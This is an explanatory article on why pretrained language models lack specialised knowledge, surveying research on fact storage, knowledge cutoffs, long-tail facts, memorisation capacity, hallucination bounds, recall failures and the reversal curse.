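# Why pretrained language models lack specialised knowledge, and how retrieval and prompts supply it

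## What does a language model know when its training ends?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, and it also learns much of their factual content. Its knowledge stops changing when its developers end the training. The model may explain well how an antibiotic works but have no information about how a particular hospital doses it.

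*Knowledge injection* is any method of giving a trained model knowledge it lacks. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to *prompt injection*, which usually means an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text that a model will later process, hoping the model will follow them.

### Tokens, weights and prompts

Language models process text in *tokens*, short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare drug name may take four or five. The number of tokens per word depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text. According to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of developer documentation from the AI company Anthropic, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with the company's current tokenizer, compared with about 750,000 with the previous one.

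*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that really did come next, x_t, and computes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. The weights come to encode facts only because facts improve the predictions. For example, weights that favour "German" after the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" produce a smaller loss than weights that favour "French". Developers usually add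 shorter stages of training on instructions and preferred answers, which turn the text predictor into an assistant. *Parametric knowledge* is whatever the resulting model can state from its weights alone, with no documents supplied.

The *prompt* is the text that a user or program gives to the trained model. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again until the answer is complete. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Context windows are now large. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model.

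During ordinary use, a language model predicts text as it does in training, but without the correction step that changes its weights. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of that conversation. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the mistake can recur unless software has saved the correction and adds it to the new prompt. Researchers are working on exceptions, such as the self-updating language models in *In-Cell Learning* (2026).

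### Where the facts sit

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a neural-network design in which text passes through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which moves information between token positions, and a *feed-forward* part, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Most researchers have looked for stored facts in the feed-forward part.

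The idea goes back largely to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that feed-forward layers account for about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and that the formula for such a layer looks like a memory:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector at one position, and K and V are two tables of weights. Each row of K is a *key*. Multiplying x by a key gives a number that is high when the text so far fits the pattern that key responds to, and the function f sets negative results to zero. Each key has a partner row in V, its *value*, which makes certain next tokens more likely. The layer adds up all the values, each multiplied by its key's number, so it works like a lookup that returns a blend of many entries.

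To test this reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students who examined the passages found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to phrases that end in a range of times. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed its key's strongest passage in at most 3.5% of cases, though chance would give only 0.0004%. In the lower layers there was almost no match. A typical input also activated hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, so a prediction seldom came from a single pair.

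*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example of how a model recalls a fact. Attention first brings "Michael" and "Jordan" together. A feed-forward layer then combines them into a single internal signal for the basketball player. That signal activates weights whose output adds "plays basketball" to the vector.

Experiments that interfere with a running model support the general picture. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), researchers corrupted a model's internal representation of a sentence's subject, then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, restoring feed-forward modules at the subject's last token had an average effect of up to 6.6%, compared with 1.6% for attention at the same place. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes this and later work as strong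 evidence that feed-forward layers store facts.

Researchers disagree about how neatly the facts are laid out there. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for single neurons (a neuron here is one key with its value) that respond to one person or place. They found one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When they reversed and tripled its activation, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found the same selective loss for 131 of the 200 well-known entities they tested. The effect was weaker in the other six models, and it may not hold for obscure subjects, which the test set left out.

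In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They tested two open models of about eight billion weights, using 2,000 factual prompts for each, and searched for sets of layers that were enough to produce the right answer but failed if any layer was removed. On average, such a set had about six layers in one model and eight in the other, including the initial layer that turns tokens into vectors. For roughly four facts in five, they also found an alternative set that produced the right answer, though they could not tell whether the models ever use these alternatives in normal operation.

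The two findings can both be true. One neuron may identify Obama while several layers are still needed to get from Obama to his place of birth. Either way, an engineer can't look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, or confirm that it is missing. In practice, people find out what a model has learned by asking it questions.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date on which its developers stop collecting documents for pretraining. Testing and release come later, so a model is already out of date when it is released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with a cutoff in June. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra.

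No single date marks where a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and this can fall well before the last training document. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. The gap may arise partly because people keep writing about events for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered. Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 in the model card for one of its faster models, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, 14 months earlier.

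Outsiders can measure where a model's knowledge ends. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. They put these questions to a range of models, had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the scores dropped. Grok-4's scores stayed high until late 2024, consistent with the cutoff of November 2024 declared by its developer, xAI. When asked directly, Grok-4 gave November 2023, so a model's own statement about its cutoff is poor evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, averaging 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the middle period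 reflects a later, more limited round of training. It might also reflect caution, since the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions from that period, and a refusal scores badly even if the model has learned the answer.

*Dated Data* (2024) showed that a web crawl from a given year contains many pages from previous years, and that the software meant to remove duplicates often misses near-identical versions of the same text. A model with a 2023 cutoff can therefore reproduce the 2022 tax code.

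A training cutoff matters more because models do not reliably decline to answer when their knowledge runs out. In the LLMLagBench test, every model was instructed to write "I don't know" where appropriate, but OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, with an average score of 0.19 over the whole period. Those questions were obviously about news, but other questions give no sign that their answers depend on the date. In a separate trial, Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B one such question, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective American limits and did not mention that the European Union had set its own limit at that level in February 2024, a few months after the model's probable cutoff.

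### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Recency is only one reason a model may lack a piece of knowledge. We distinguish four because they call for different remedies, though several can apply at once.

- **Private knowledge** was never in the training data. Hospital protocols, customer contracts and a company's internal code are normally out of reach of the people who assemble the collections, and a later cutoff does not change that.
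- **Rare knowledge** was in the data but appeared in few documents. Specialists call such items *long-tail facts*. The side effects of a seldom-used drug may be public and still have left only a faint trace in the weights, or none.
- **New knowledge** came into existence after the cutoff. If it is public and widely discussed, the next model will probably have it.
- **Procedural know-how** is knowledge of how to do a job well, and much of it never reaches paper. An experienced insurance underwriter can tell which applications deserve a second look, and has probably never written down how. Textbooks hold the official procedure, so a model may have learned that and nothing of the practice around it.

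Unwritten know-how is harder to supply than private, rare or new facts. Those facts usually exist in some document that one could give the model, but someone has to write the know-how down first.

There are three broad ways to supply the missing knowledge. Developers can continue training the model on new material, which adjusts its weights. They can leave the weights unchanged and have software retrieve relevant passages from a document collection for each question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Or someone can write facts, instructions or worked examples directly into the prompt. Retrieval also adds text to the prompt, but that text is selected by a search. Information that reaches the model through its input, whether retrieved or written by a person, is called *contextual knowledge*.

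Suppose the published guideline for a drug recommends 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, but one hospital revised its own rule last month to 7 mg/kg. A doctor there asks a language model how much to give a patient who weighs 70 kg.

The hospital's rule is newer than the model's cutoff and exists only in the hospital's internal documents. A model with a later cutoff would still lack it, because the rule is private. The rule itself is written down in one line, but the habits around it may be unwritten know-how, such as which weight the pharmacists use for a very obese patient. The published guideline is neither private nor new, and if the drug is common, the training data probably repeated the guideline many times. Without the hospital's document, the model will therefore probably follow the guideline and answer 700 mg, instead of the 490 mg that the hospital's rule gives.

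## Why do specialised facts go missing from the weights?

When a model lacks a specialised fact that was in its training data, the cause is usually limited exposure or limited capacity. *Exposure* is the number of times the training text states a fact, and *capacity* is the amount of information the weights can hold. Researchers have studied exposure mainly with real web text, and capacity mainly with invented facts in small models.

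### Exposure

Training adjusts the weights slightly for each stretch of text, so a fact's influence depends on how often it comes up. In web text, a small share of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that rare facts produce few, irregular adjustments, which adjustments for more common material can overwrite. A model can also reduce its loss without learning a fact, by predicting whatever is typical. For example, it may describe a particular person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

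To measure the effect of exposure, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text using *entity linking*, in which software finds the names of people, places and things and matches each to an entry in a reference database. The counts are rough. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

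They then used quiz questions from a set called TriviaQA to test models whose training data is public. The largest, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion weights. Its accuracy was 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents, and above 55% on questions with about 10,000. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million weights.

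Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers to another question set, Natural Questions, whose annotators could see the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

A retraining experiment gave more direct evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web collection called C4. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly.

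Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data or larger models would close the gap. Different web collections cover much the same facts, and document counts from one had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with those from another. Accuracy on rare questions rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain needed several times as many weights. Extending that line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on the rare questions in Natural Questions. That is about six million times the size of the largest model they tested, and later models have trained on far more text, so the figure is better read as a sign of how slowly accuracy grew than as a forecast.

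Mallen and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), using a question set called PopQA. They used the popularity of a question's subject on Wikipedia, instead of document counts, as a stand-in for its frequency in the training text, and found that accuracy rose with popularity. Both teams also found that retrieved documents help with rare facts.

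### Facts that appear only once

A newly pretrained model's accuracy on some facts has a mathematical limit. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) considers *arbitrary* facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It proves that under certain conditions a model will make false claims of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

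Their result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question that no other example answers. E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model is *calibrated*. A calibrated model is confident in its answers about as often as its training data warrants.

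Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone who appears only once. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time when asked about people drawn from the same population. With only a million statements and the same share, this lower bound on the error rate falls below 8%, so the bound is informative only for large collections.

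The errors come from people who never appear in the training text. They need not involve people who appear once, since a model could memorise all of those birthdays. If a fifth of the statements in the training text each concern someone mentioned nowhere else, about a fifth of further statements will probably introduce someone new. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. The model cannot know the new people's birthdays, but its training text is full of dates stated with confidence, and a calibrated model states dates about as confidently.

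Adding more weights does not remove this limit. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model could keep its error rate down to about s, so in the birthday example even the best calibrated model would be wrong roughly 18% to 20% of the time.

The argument covers only arbitrary facts, and many specialised facts are partly predictable. Pharmacology narrows the range of plausible doses for a drug, though a model cannot infer from it that one hospital chose 7 mg/kg. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found that even facts seen once can be useful where there are patterns to learn. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts seen once. Models trained on larger shares correctly proposed more chemical formulas and DNA changes that scientists reported only after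 the models' cutoffs.

The argument also applies only to *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, because an overconfident model could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence. Later training can undo this. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it is badly calibrated in their sense.

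Simulations support both parts of the argument. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the model became less calibrated and in some cases made half as many false statements.

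Assistants still guess after the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai's team partly blames the tests developers use. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score than admitting ignorance.

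### Capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They then trained models from scratch on nothing but short biographies of these people, written in many different wordings. Because the details were random, a model could predict them only by storing them.

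Allen-Zhu and Li measured the stored knowledge in *bits*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All of a person's details come to 47.6 bits. After training, the model's loss on those details measures the remaining uncertainty, and subtracting this from 47.6 bits gives the amount the model has learned about each person. They added up the bits over all the people, included the information in the names, and divided by the number of weights. Ignoring the names, a model with 10 million weights that had learned 420,000 people perfectly would hold 20 million bits, or 2 bits per weight.

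The limit was close to two bits of knowledge per weight. Models with one million to half a billion weights reached it regardless of their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3 bits. But they needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to do so, and with 100 exposures they stored only about 1 bit per weight. An exposure is any statement of the fact, in any wording, so one pass through a web crawl might give a model a million exposures to the capital of the United States and one to the dose of an obscure drug.

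Attention layers can store facts, as well as feed-forward layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers, models trained with 1,000 exposures to each fact still reached 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, removing those layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the figure higher, at about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They calculated how many bits it would take to encode all the strings using the trained model's predictions, and subtracted that from the strings' total bits to get the amount memorised. As they added strings, this amount rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. Doubling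 the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Morris and colleagues say little about why their figure is higher. The most likely reason is that the two teams counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token, which was all their models had to learn. The set-up clearly matters, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same general method with random labels in place of random strings and estimated only about 0.8 bits per weight. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant of these for ordinary facts stated in ordinary prose.

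The result also depended on long training. When training stopped in one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the model had processed each of its eight million training strings about 250 times but had stored only a little over half of what it could hold.

### From capacity to missing facts

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 16 billion bits, enough for the details of 336 million fictional people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. By that estimate, a model small enough to run on a good laptop could store all of it, but real models of that size lack much of what is in Wikipedia.

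Specialised facts go missing partly because few of them get close to 1,000 exposures, and partly because the weights also have to encode the rest of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the second reason by mixing their biographies with "junk", text that contained no useful knowledge. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact had 100 exposures, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures per fact, they stored less than models trained without junk did with 100 exposures.

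The table extrapolates these ratios to a model with 8 billion weights, from experiments whose largest model had half a billion.

| Training conditions | Bits of useful knowledge per weight | Fictional people stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 336 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 168 million |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | about 0.05 | about 8 million |

Real training text falls somewhere between pure biography and mostly junk, so a real model does too. It is certainly short of space. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of that text. Much of the text is repetitive or predictable and needs little space, but the model still cannot keep everything, and training makes it more likely to keep what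 appears often.

A language model tends to store the facts that its training text repeats most often, and its capacity roughly determines how many it stores. A specialised fact, which is repeated less often, can therefore be missing even from a model with room for billions of facts, because more common material has taken up the space.

Developers can partly offset the loss from junk data by marking useful passages. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of each one, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned from the training data alone that marked passages were worth storing.

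### Testing the account on real models

If this account is right, larger models should know rarer facts, and better training methods should not help much at a fixed size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, April 2026, revised later that year) tested both predictions. Bojie Li is not the Li who co-wrote with Allen-Zhu.

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask for details such as the year a museum opened. Another 345 each name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Language models wrote most of the easy questions. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

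Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing strength, from one with half a billion weights to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six could answer. The tested models have no access to documents, and each model's score is its average share of correct answers across the seven tiers.

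Li plotted the scores of 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, against the logarithm of their size. A straight line accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. On that line, scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, from about 39% at 8 billion weights to about 55% at 80 billion and about 70% at 800 billion.

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. Among these models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used per token, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. This fits the idea that facts take up space throughout the model.

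Release date made almost no difference to Li's scores for models of a fixed size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, these scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. General ability at a fixed size has improved quickly. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. If knowledge had improved as fast as some researchers estimate general ability has, Li's scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

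The flat trend might hide a small improvement. Li gives no credit for a refusal, and some newer models refuse more often, which lowers their scores even if they have stored more facts. But a gain near 1.3 points a month would probably still show in the scores.

The method is much less reliable for Li's main aim, which was to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights. Two independent researchers, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), checked the work in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers share a name. They also found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that this helped small models most. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5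 to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they did not consider reliable either.

Li accepted the criticism and said the paper, code and data had taken about four days to produce with an AI agent. The revised version drops 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The flat time trend, which is the more important result here, remained in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made.

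### What current models know

Li's test also shows how far the best models have got. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and not among the models tested. The strongest models have nearly all the facts in the easier tiers, so the overall scores understate the differences between them. The sixth tier separates them better:

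| Model | All tiers | Sixth tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 20.3% |

On the seventh tier, the best models answered 22% to 28% of questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A typical example from this tier is a computer scientist whose papers have few citations.

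A low score does not prove that the facts are missing from the weights. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it also refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%, so it may have stored many of those facts without stating them.

Models differ widely in what they do when they lack an answer. When Google's small Gemma models did not answer a question from the hardest three tiers correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time and seldom refused. Anthropic's models gave a wrong answer in about 11% of such cases on average, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 98%, and the smallest GPT-5 models in 3% to 4%. A user of a Gemma model will therefore get little warning when the model lacks a specialised fact.

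A subject's fame is a poor guide to what a model knows about it. For places and institutions with entries in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, they got 30% of names and 26% of years right. A model needs separate exposures to each fact about a subject, and although thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, few of them say when it opened.

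Whether a model learns a fact also depends on how often people mention it when they write about the subject. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 percentage points better than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because citations are full of journal names and dates. They knew the founding years of towns about 31 points worse than predicted. A town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while most other documents that mention the town are about its weather, sport or transport.

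The questions about computer scientists come closest to specialised professional knowledge. Models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with more than 10,000, yet citation measures explained only about a third of the variation. Models recognised specialists in programming languages 44% of the time and specialists in computer architecture only 18% of the time, even though the architecture specialists had slightly more citations on average. Li suspects that tutorials, blog posts and course notes explain the difference, though the study did not measure them. Recognition rates were at least 86% for researchers whose names are attached to a widely used software tool, however few citations they had.

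The same unevenness appears in medicine and law. Models generally do well on common conditions, but Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant symptoms. In law, models can answer standard bar exam questions correctly and still invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedure and rarely cited cases.

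## Can a model store a fact and still fail to produce it?

When a model gives a wrong answer about a local statute, its weights may not contain the statute, or they may contain it but the model failed to produce it in response to that question. Researchers call the first problem a failure of *encoding* and the second a failure of *recall*. A better prompt can sometimes fix a recall failure, but it cannot bring out a fact that the weights do not contain.

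*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured separately whether 13 models had encoded facts and whether they could recall them. The team judged both from the models' answers because it had no access to the weights of models such as GPT-5.

### How WikiProfile works

The team's benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. A language model selected the facts and wrote the questions, and the researchers checked the doubtful ones by hand. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

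To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the article's text up to the missing name, ending "along with bassist", and asked it to continue. A second version kept the earlier text but replaced the last sentence with a question asking for the name. Both versions resemble the pretraining text in which the fact probably appeared.

Four questions, asked without the article, tested the model's knowledge. Two *direct* questions asked for the bassist in different wordings, and two *reverse* questions named the bassist and asked for the band.

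Each model answered every question eight times. A language model graded the answers, and each question received a score:

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The score excludes partly correct answers and responses that did not attempt the question. A model succeeds on a question if g is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it succeeds on at least one of the two questions with context, and *knows* the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions without context.

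The researchers also ran each model with and without *thinking*, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer. They did not allow thinking in the encoding test, because a model might use it to work out a fact it had not stored. The combinations give five profiles. The table shows how often each occurred in two leading models of the time and in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights.

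| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
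| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking reduced those figures to 11% and 12%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without it.

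These figures make recall look somewhat worse than it is, because encoding requires only one success out of two, while knowledge requires four out of four. By these standards, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded. If only the two direct questions count, it failed on about 17%, which is still a large share for simple questions about facts it could complete in context.

Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that larger models recall a greater share of the facts they store, although the researchers also conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better. As the Gemma 3 models grew from one billion to 27 billion weights, recall failures fell from about 91% to 41% of encoded facts. Failures rose from 13% to 32% of all facts, but the larger model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall.

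### Rare facts

For facts in Wikipedia, at least, the strongest models' poor performance on rare facts now seems to be largely a problem of recall, though it earlier looked like one of storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages they used with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of five points. Among the facts it had encoded, the gap in recall between popular and rare facts was about 21 points. Small models had much larger gaps in encoding, as the storage explanation predicts.

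Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest:

| Share of encoded facts recalled | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most-viewed pages | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-viewed pages | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not answer the reverse question of who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

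Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that all put the name first. Asked who directed the film, the largest model never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one. The models answered correctly when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem affects parametric but not contextual knowledge.

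The likely cause is that training on a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name adjusts the weights to make her name more likely after his, without making his more likely after hers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, if the training data contains only one direction, the weights that would link the names in the other direction stay at zero.

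Larger training collections help only when they also include the fact written in the reverse order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They reduced it by training on every text twice, once in the normal order and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

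Researchers disagree about whether the curse is a failure of recall or of encoding. Calderon and colleagues argue for recall, citing multiple-choice versions of their questions. With four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could therefore recognise an answer they could not produce.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries in their weights. They trained small models to fill in hidden words, which does teach reversal. A four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 answered 45% of reverse questions correctly on invented facts about celebrities. The score fell to zero when the training never required the model to predict the celebrity's name. Even in the successful models, the internal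 representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart.

The multiple-choice result does not rule out separate entries. Listing "Love and Money" as an option puts the band's name in the prompt, so the model can check the link from the band to the bassist, the direction in which it learned the fact. Thinking may work similarly, by producing candidate names for the model to check. Under either account, a model may fail a question in one direction and still hold enough information to answer it with help.

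### Facts in only one wording

A model can also memorise a text perfectly but still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Part 3.1* (2023) of their series on the physics of language models, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on the other half.

When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came first after the name. With five differently worded biographies per person, and the sentences in random order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. Repeating the single biographies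 did not have the same effect, and a larger model still failed after 1,350 passes through them.

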